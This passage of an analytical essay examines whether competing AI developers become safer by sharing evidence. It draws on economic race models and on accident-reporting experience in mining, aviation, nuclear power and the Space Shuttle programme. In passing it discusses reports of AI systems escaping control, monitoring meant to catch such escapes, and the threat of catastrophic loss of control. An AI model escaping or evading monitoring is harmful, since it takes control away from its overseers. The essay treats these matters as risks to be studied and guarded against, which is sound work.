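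This observer becomes certain of the wrong answer only if more than one developer in six releases regardless. Below that, it learns the truth, but more slowly. When everyone learns by watching everyone else, there may be no such margin for error. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, studied people who each get one private signal and then repeatedly see what randomly chosen others do. Their actions depend on their tastes as well as their beliefs, and everyone is slightly wrong about how tastes vary. If the truth can lie anywhere in a range, even a tiny misperception can make them all certain of the same wrong value, whatever the truth is. This happens because they give their own signals less weight over time, and the actions they learn from reflect the truth only through other people's beliefs, which have the same fault.

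For developers, the misjudged taste would be how badly rivals need to release. The result concerns a permanent mistake, not just slow learning, but it only partly applies to AI because developers keep testing and so keep getting new evidence. Frick and colleagues also found that small misperceptions do no lasting harm when there are only a few possible answers. Watching rivals is therefore a safer way to judge whether a safeguard would hold than to judge how large the danger is.

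Giving rivals' actions slightly too little weight seems better than giving them too much. In *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023), people who mildly underrate the quality of others' information learn efficiently as a group.

Some kinds of competition make actions more informative. *Congested Observational Learning* (Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues, 2014) models a choice in which an option becomes less attractive as more people choose it. Crowding eventually pushes somebody towards the other option, and if their choice depends on their private evidence, everyone learns from it. When each signal is right two thirds of the time and there is no crowding, the group's shared belief can never exceed 80% certainty. If each person who has already chosen an option reduces its value to a newcomer by a tenth of the benefit of choosing correctly, that belief must eventually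 pass 96%, whether or not it is correct. But people may also switch back and forth purely because of crowding, which reveals nothing about their evidence. And in an AI race, each release probably increases the disadvantage of waiting, which pushes developers towards the popular choice rather than away from it.

Competition also affects which tests developers run. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that competition rewards developers for fixing frequent faults that customers notice, such as invented facts, but hardly rewards work on rare catastrophes. Trout cites press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them after release. Trout proposes compulsory insurance and works for a company that insures AI, which creates an interest in this conclusion, but the incentive seems real. In the urn example, if a developer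 that follows the majority of its draws makes three draws instead of 11, its verdict of "safe" should multiply the odds of safety by 1.8 instead of 3.1.

### Knowing the danger and racing anyway

Suppose six developers want to avoid a catastrophe, and each runs the earlier bell-curve test once. If the danger is real, each has a 31% chance of missing it, so there is an 89% chance that at least one misses it and goes ahead. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and Trout warns that it applies to AI developers however good their intentions. If the six pool their results and all abide by the answer, the chance that any of them goes ahead falls to 11%. For a shared hazard, this may be the largest benefit of sharing evidence.

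Developers still have to act on what they learn. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

Gan models three developers that understand the danger perfectly but race anyway. They are crossing a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time and lowers the risk at every later stage, so a slower developer reaches each stage better prepared, although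 it also spends longer there. A developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

| How the three developers set their pace | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Each chooses for itself, and speed helps to win the prize | 18 months | 75% |
| Each chooses for itself, but speed does not affect the prize | 55 months | 12% |
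| One common rule binds all three | 69 months | 6% |
| One common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |

The gap comes from how much safety a developer demands in return for waiting. A racing developer accepts one more month of delay only if that lowers the sum of the monthly risks over the whole period by at least 8.3 percentage points. Of this, 0.25 points compensate for getting its profits later, 0.5 points arise because it counts only its third of the danger that its speed adds, and 7.5 points make up for the better odds of winning that it would give up. Under a common rule, everyone waits together, so nobody's odds change and a reduction of 0.25 points is enough.

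These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the value of a head start to produce that share. The 69 months is the model's result from these inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%.

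A developer that learns of the danger and slows down alone achieves much less. If it adopts the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

Better safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, but competing developers respond by moving faster, which offsets some of the gain. If each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace, but only to 66% after developers sped up. Shared safety findings might have a similar effect, since they too would let each developer learn more from the same effort. They would still make everyone safer, but by less than if developers kept the same pace.

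### Publishing every capability finding

Gan finds that if every developer published all its capability findings at once, the race would slow to the pace a common rule would set, without anyone enforcing it.

Such publication would remove both reasons for excessive speed. Each advance would reach all three developers together, so nobody could get ahead and speed would no longer help to win the prize. Each developer would also take the whole danger into account. In the ordinary race, extra research brings a developer's own arrival forward in full but adds only a third as much to the danger for the industry. With everything published, the same research moves all three developers forward by a third as much. Benefit and danger shrink in the same proportion, so the developer faces the same trade-off as under a common rule.

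The result depends on developers publishing all their research immediately. A developer that publishes late has a head start until it does, and one that keeps some research secret regains a private reason to speed up. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too. Publishing only to domestic developers would require a way to keep the findings from foreigners. The model covers only the danger from misaligned AI, not what criminals might do with published methods. These limits make the result more useful for explaining why developers race than for setting policy.

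### Seeing how far a rival has got

Developers can also learn how advanced a rival's AI systems are without learning how it built them. Economic models give conflicting results on whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) suggests that whether competing firms race depends on the risk of disaster. In its model, two firms can change their speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms can go. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, they can keep pace with safety research, because each knows that if it pulls ahead, the other will start racing.

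That threat works only if the other firm notices. If a firm's internal models stay hidden until it deploys them, it can race in secret and build a lead that its rival can never close. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay between development and deployment is short enough. With the profit figures from one of the paper's examples and a constant risk whenever a firm is ahead of safety, raising that risk from 0.7 to 0.9 roughly triples the delay the firms can tolerate. Shared evidence that the danger is larger than developers thought could therefore make restraint easier to sustain, and reassuring evidence could make it harder. Openness makes restraint possible but does not ensure it. Racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay, because neither firm gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race.

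An older model suggests the opposite. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

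| Conditions | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability varies from 0 to 2, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capability varies from 0 to 0.5, and a rival's success is half as good as one's own | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The percentages are the chance of disaster. In the first row, the danger grows as the teams know more. When capabilities are public, the leader can see how close its rival is and cuts safety just enough to stay in front. If it leads by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that when rivalry is mild and capability varies little, as in the second row, public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. The danger is still lowest when no team knows any team's capability,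 including its own.

The results differ mainly because teams in the older model choose once and cannot respond to one another, so a team can use information about a rival only to judge how much safety it must give up to win. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm can use the same information to catch a rival that breaks away and respond. A firm in the newer model also has something left to protect when it is behind, because it still earns profits, whereas in the first row of the table, losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster.

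Real developers revise their plans many times a year, which favours the newer model. But unless they already expect one another to show restraint, news that a rival has almost caught up may well have the effect that Armstrong and colleagues describe. Even when firms can respond, faster news does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart, endless racing sustains itself when news is very slow, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to notice in time. Yet if each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational, somewhat faster news can also do harm, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop, and neither wants to stop first.

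### Safety findings and capability findings

None of these models directly covers the exchange of incident reports. A report of how an AI system escaped, or of a monitoring method that would have caught the escape, mainly helps other developers reduce the danger, whereas a new training method mainly helps them build stronger systems. The case for sharing training methods depends on developers sharing everything.

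Partial sharing of capability findings could be worse than none, because it would bring weaker developers closer to the leader without removing the reward for getting ahead. In the older model, two teams that know they are equally capable both give up safety altogether, because the slightest cut in safety would win the race. Equality is harmless in Gan's case of full publication only because a developer that found a faster method would have to share it with its rivals immediately.

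A test of how well a model automates AI research shows how near a danger may be, but rivals can also learn from the result how quickly the model's developer is advancing. Much of what Anthropic redacted from METR's report on Anthropic's research speed was evidence of this kind. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside the companies, as METR has done, could reveal internal progress before deployment. If developers had agreed on a pace, such an evaluator could confirm that each was keeping to it without telling the others how its models were made.

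## What other industries learned from shared accident reports

Investigators have studied accidents at airlines, railways, mines and nuclear plants for decades, so researchers can check whether firms became safer after accidents at other firms. Several studies have found that they did, although it is hard to separate the effect of this learning from that of other improvements over the same years.

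### Did firms become safer after others' accidents?

The clearest estimate comes from American coal mines. In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, Madsen (2009) used data from 1983 to 2006 to estimate how a fatal accident changed the chance of later ones at the same mine and elsewhere. The sample covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*. For two years after a fatal accident, the chance of another at the same mine was about 85% lower. Across all the country's mines, it was about 2.5% to 3% lower.

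The smaller effect matters more because it applies to every mine. A given mine has a fatal accident about once in 250 years, so cutting its risk by 85% for two years prevents about 0.007 accidents. The whole industry had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5% cut prevents about one a year. Taken at face value, these figures mean that almost all the benefit of an accident's lessons went to other mines. But the 2.5% estimate may be too high. If the effects of a typical year's 39 accidents compounded, they would cut every mine's risk by 63%, so some of this apparent learning was probably general progress in mining. The effect on other mines also grew stronger after three or four years, which BYU News attributes to tighter regulation.

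*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) measured other firms' experience less directly, by the total miles the airline industry had flown. It examined 310 American airlines that had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. It related each airline's yearly rate of such events to the industry's miles and to the airline's own record over the previous three years, allowing for its size, age and profits. Among airlines with varied fleets, a doubling of the industry's miles went with about two fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of 2.8. Airlines that flew few types of aircraft showed no such drop. Other airlines' accidents alone can hardly explain an effect this large. The industry's total miles only rise, so they also reflect better technology and stricter rules, as Haunschild and Sullivan acknowledge.

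Their stronger result was that airlines had fewer accidents when their own past accidents had more varied causes. An airline whose past events were one standard deviation more varied had about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of 4.1 for all airlines. One executive described two accidents within a year. In the first, a pilot took off without de-icing, and in the second, mechanics forgot to refit covers on the engines. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline investigated further and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had contributed to both. Repeating one type of error did not generally make that type rarer. If this carries over to AI, a developer would learn more from a report of an unfamiliar failure than from another report of a familiar one.

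Organisations also forget. At the coal mines, the 85% reduction had disappeared after about five years. Madsen noted that 37% of mine employees leave their jobs each year. At that rate, only about a tenth of the people working at a mine when an accident happened would still work there five years later.

Madsen and Vinit Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) measured how quickly organisations that launch rockets forget what they learn. It covered more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. In a logistic regression, organisations with past failures were less likely to fail again. After a year, they retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*.

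These figures describe what launchers learned from their own record. Launchers have also repeated one another's mistakes. The Space Review recounts how SpaceX lost its third Falcon 1 rocket when leftover thrust pushed the first stage into the second. About 40 years earlier, an Atlas and then a Thor missile had caught up with their payloads for the same reason.

### A method that finds learning in random data

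Many studies of this kind, including those of airlines, railways and launches, predict each outcome from running totals of past experience and past failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tested the standard version of this method on simulated records of 1,000 attempts, each with a fixed 1% chance of failure. The method usually produced strong evidence of learning, although no learning had occurred.

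One reason is that a run of successes can end only with a failure, so failures seem to follow a build-up of successes. Each failure also raises the failure count just as a new run of successes begins, which makes it look as if somebody learned from the failure.

Bennett and Snyder also used records of American liver transplants. The standard method showed about half as much apparent learning in the real records as in random ones. A corrected method showed no learning. If anything, a patient was more likely to die within a day of surgery when the previous patient at the same centre had.

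Bennett and Snyder do not conclude that the earlier findings are wrong, since those studies used different controls and measures. Their first objection probably matters less for learning from rivals, because a rival's accident does not end a firm's own run of successes. But rivals' accidents accumulate year by year while technology and regulation improve, and that improvement is easy to mistake for learning in a regression. The studies make it plausible that firms learn from one another's accidents, but do not establish how much they learn.

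### Who carries the lesson

In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (2007), Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin analysed the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They found that when a railroad's accident rate was far from the level it aimed for, it benefited less from its own experience and more from other railroads'.

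In *My Accident or Yours?*, Dahlin and Baum (2025) studied the same industry over the same years and found that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own. The lessons came through outside agencies that investigated accidents and issued recommendations or rules. Similarly, Madsen and Desai found in *No Firm Is an Island* that the rate at which large airlines worldwide learned from failures between 1981 and 2011 depended on how strongly and actively industry-level bodies monitored them.

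Firms can still ignore a good recommendation. Haunschild and Sullivan note that British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, but Air France had not made them when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000. After a train carrying toxic vinyl chloride derailed in Kentucky in 1980, investigators partly blamed dangerously worn rail. Carrier Management (2026) reports that track defects still contribute to about a quarter of rail accidents, and describes a cycle in which the industry opposes new safety rules, and regulators and Congress fail to act.

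### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how soon their clearance allowed them to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's.

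The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA, which had no power to punish them, to collect and analyse the reports through the new Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can send reports to NASA. Its analysts, many of them retired pilots or controllers, read the reports and sometimes call the reporter for details. They remove anything that could identify the people involved and send the part of the form with the reporter's name back as a receipt. If a hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can fix it. It also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database of reports, which rival airlines can read.

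The FAA cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, as long as the violation was not deliberate and was the pilot's first in five years. So pilots have a selfish reason to report their mistakes. Fear of superiors may hinder learning. Haunschild and Sullivan cite a study in which private pilots learned more from their accidents than airline pilots did. The study's explanation was that airline pilots have to answer to supervisors.

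The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but nobody can say how many accidents it has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may mean more danger or only more willingness to report. Accident rates don't show how many it has prevented either. According to ISHN's *Workplaces can learn from commercial aviation*, the fatal accident rate of American airlines stopped falling in the early 1990s, about 15 years after the system began.

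In the late 1990s airlines, manufacturers, unions and the government began to analyse accident data together and agree on fixes. The FAA says this work, along with new aircraft, new rules and other measures, cut the risk of death by 83% between 1998 and 2008. There was no comparison group, so the contribution of shared data is unknown. But the fall in risk after this joint work is consistent with the railway findings, in which reports helped most when someone was responsible for turning them into changes.

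### The nuclear operators' institute

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 also repeated an earlier mistake. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they realised what was wrong in time. The lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. When a similar valve stuck open there, they also cut back the cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted.

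American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of 1979, and every company that runs a U.S. nuclear plant belongs to it. Plants send INPO reports on equipment failures and other events. INPO's staff read these alongside the reports that plants must file with the government regulator, look for patterns and send warnings to all members. The most serious warnings include recommendations that every plant must address.

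INPO also checks what plants do with its warnings. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experts from other companies spends weeks evaluating each plant. INPO grades the plant, and the chief executives of all the companies hear how their plants compare. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs. The evaluations and grades are not public.

Unlike the pilots' system, which publishes reports but hides who made them, INPO keeps its reports from the public but lets its members know whose plant did badly. This puts pressure on the company to improve. The Frontier Model Forum also keeps what its members share from the public, but its accounts of its first year mention no inspections or grades.

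The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. But the government regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, and every operator joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members.

INPO also had a serious failure, again at Davis-Besse. In 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water. The industry had circulated warnings about this kind of corrosion since the 1980s.

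### When a near miss looks like a success

Sharing a near miss helps only if the people who hear of it treat it as a warning. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people do in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants, including NASA staff and students, read about a manager who had taken risks with an uncrewed spacecraft. In one version the mission succeeded, in another only luck saved it, and in a third it failed. Participants judged the manager about as favourably when luck saved the mission as when it succeeded, and much more favourably than when it failed, though the manager had made the same decisions in all three versions.

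In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive than those who did not, although both groups had the same figures for the chance of damage.

Later experiments about hurricanes, run with Matthew Cronin, found that the details of a near miss could reverse its effect. People were less inclined to buy flood insurance if they heard only that a house had escaped earlier storms, but they did not become complacent if they also heard that a tree had crushed a neighbour's car. Developers who read about the escape of another developer's AI model might likewise be reassured if they learn only that no harm resulted, and alarmed if they also learn what the model could have reached.

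The same pattern appears in real airlines. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined whether American airlines could keep improving now that accidents were so rare. Airlines made safety improvements after their own and other airlines' accidents, but after near misses only when there were obvious signs of serious danger, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). Madsen said that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does, but that seemingly harmless ones "might be slipping through the cracks". At the coal mines, a minor accident lowered the chance of a fatal one at the same mine by only 7%, and only for a year.

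### How NASA came to trust the Space Shuttle

Wrong beliefs about safety persisted twice in the Space Shuttle programme, even though its engineers and managers shared a great deal of data. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a fault as normal because nothing terrible has followed from it.

In the first case, hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. This had happened on several flights, all of which returned safely. On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer warned that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing. NASA and the manufacturer then compared temperatures on the flights with damaged rings. Damage had occurred in both warm and cool weather, so there seemed to be no pattern.

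NASA had looked only at earlier flights with damaged rings, so it could not compare how often damage occurred in cold and warm weather. Challenger launched in near-freezing weather and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing its crew of seven. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster added the flights without damage. All four flights launched below 65°F (18°C) had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 launched in warmer weather. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. The true chance of finding such a pattern is somewhat higher, because the commission could see the data before choosing the temperature at which to divide the flights.

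The second case involved insulating foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank. The shuttle's designers had required that no debris hit the craft, yet investigators later found that the tank had shed foam on at least 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. In October 2002, a piece hit one of Atlantis's boosters. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) recounts that little investigation followed because the mission had succeeded. NASA let the next shuttle fly with the problem unsolved. In January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank hit Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven crew members.

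Foam had come off that part of the tank on at least six earlier missions, and the shuttle had returned safely each time. This was weak evidence of safety, because even if losing that foam destroyed the shuttle 39% of the time, there would be a 5% chance of six safe returns in a row. Yet each safe return made the next loss of foam seem more routine.

In both cases, shared data helped to sustain the belief. Engineers recorded the damage and presented it at meetings where managers decided whether to fly, but the managers took the shuttles' survival as proof that the fault was acceptable. They reconsidered only after a disaster. During Columbia's last flight, engineers estimated the damage with a model based on much smaller pieces of debris. After Columbia was lost, an independent board ran a test that NASA could have run years earlier. It had engineers fire a block of foam at a shuttle wing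 panel, and the foam punched a hole about 16 inches (40 cm) wide.

The space shuttle programme came close to locking in a wrong consensus about safety. NASA kept receiving reports of foam strikes but had stopped treating them as evidence of danger, and more reports of the same kind would probably not have changed its managers' minds.

### How far the comparison reaches

The industries that learned from shared reports had many accidents and survived them. American airlines had about 90 accidents and incidents a year in Haunschild and Sullivan's data, and the mines had 39 fatal accidents a year. Even with that many accidents, researchers struggle to tell how much firms learned from one another. AI developers may be unable to apply the lessons of a catastrophic loss of control after it happens. So far they have had mostly near misses and smaller incidents, the kind of event from which airlines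 and mines learned least.

Those industries also changed their technology slowly. The same types of aircraft and reactor operate for decades, so a faulty valve at one plant is good evidence about the same valve at another. Even so, Haunschild and Sullivan's model fitted best when it counted only the last three years of an airline's events and gave the older of those less weight. AI developers replace their leading models several times in three years, so a lesson about one model may be out of date before others act on it. Lessons about test environments and monitoring should last longer, because developers can carry them from one model to the next.

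Nuclear operators also had less to lose by being frank. When they founded INPO, most American utilities were regional monopolies, so describing a stuck valve did not help a competitor win their customers. Every utility knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against nuclear power. AI developers share that concern, but they compete directly for customers.

The largest difference may be that AI has no independent investigator. When an American airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates, with or without the airline's consent. It publishes its findings and recommendations, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. GovAI and CSET have proposed independent investigations for AI. In Dahlin and Baum's study, railroads learned from one another's accidents largely through such outside bodies, so AI developers that only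 exchange reports among themselves may learn much less than railroads did.
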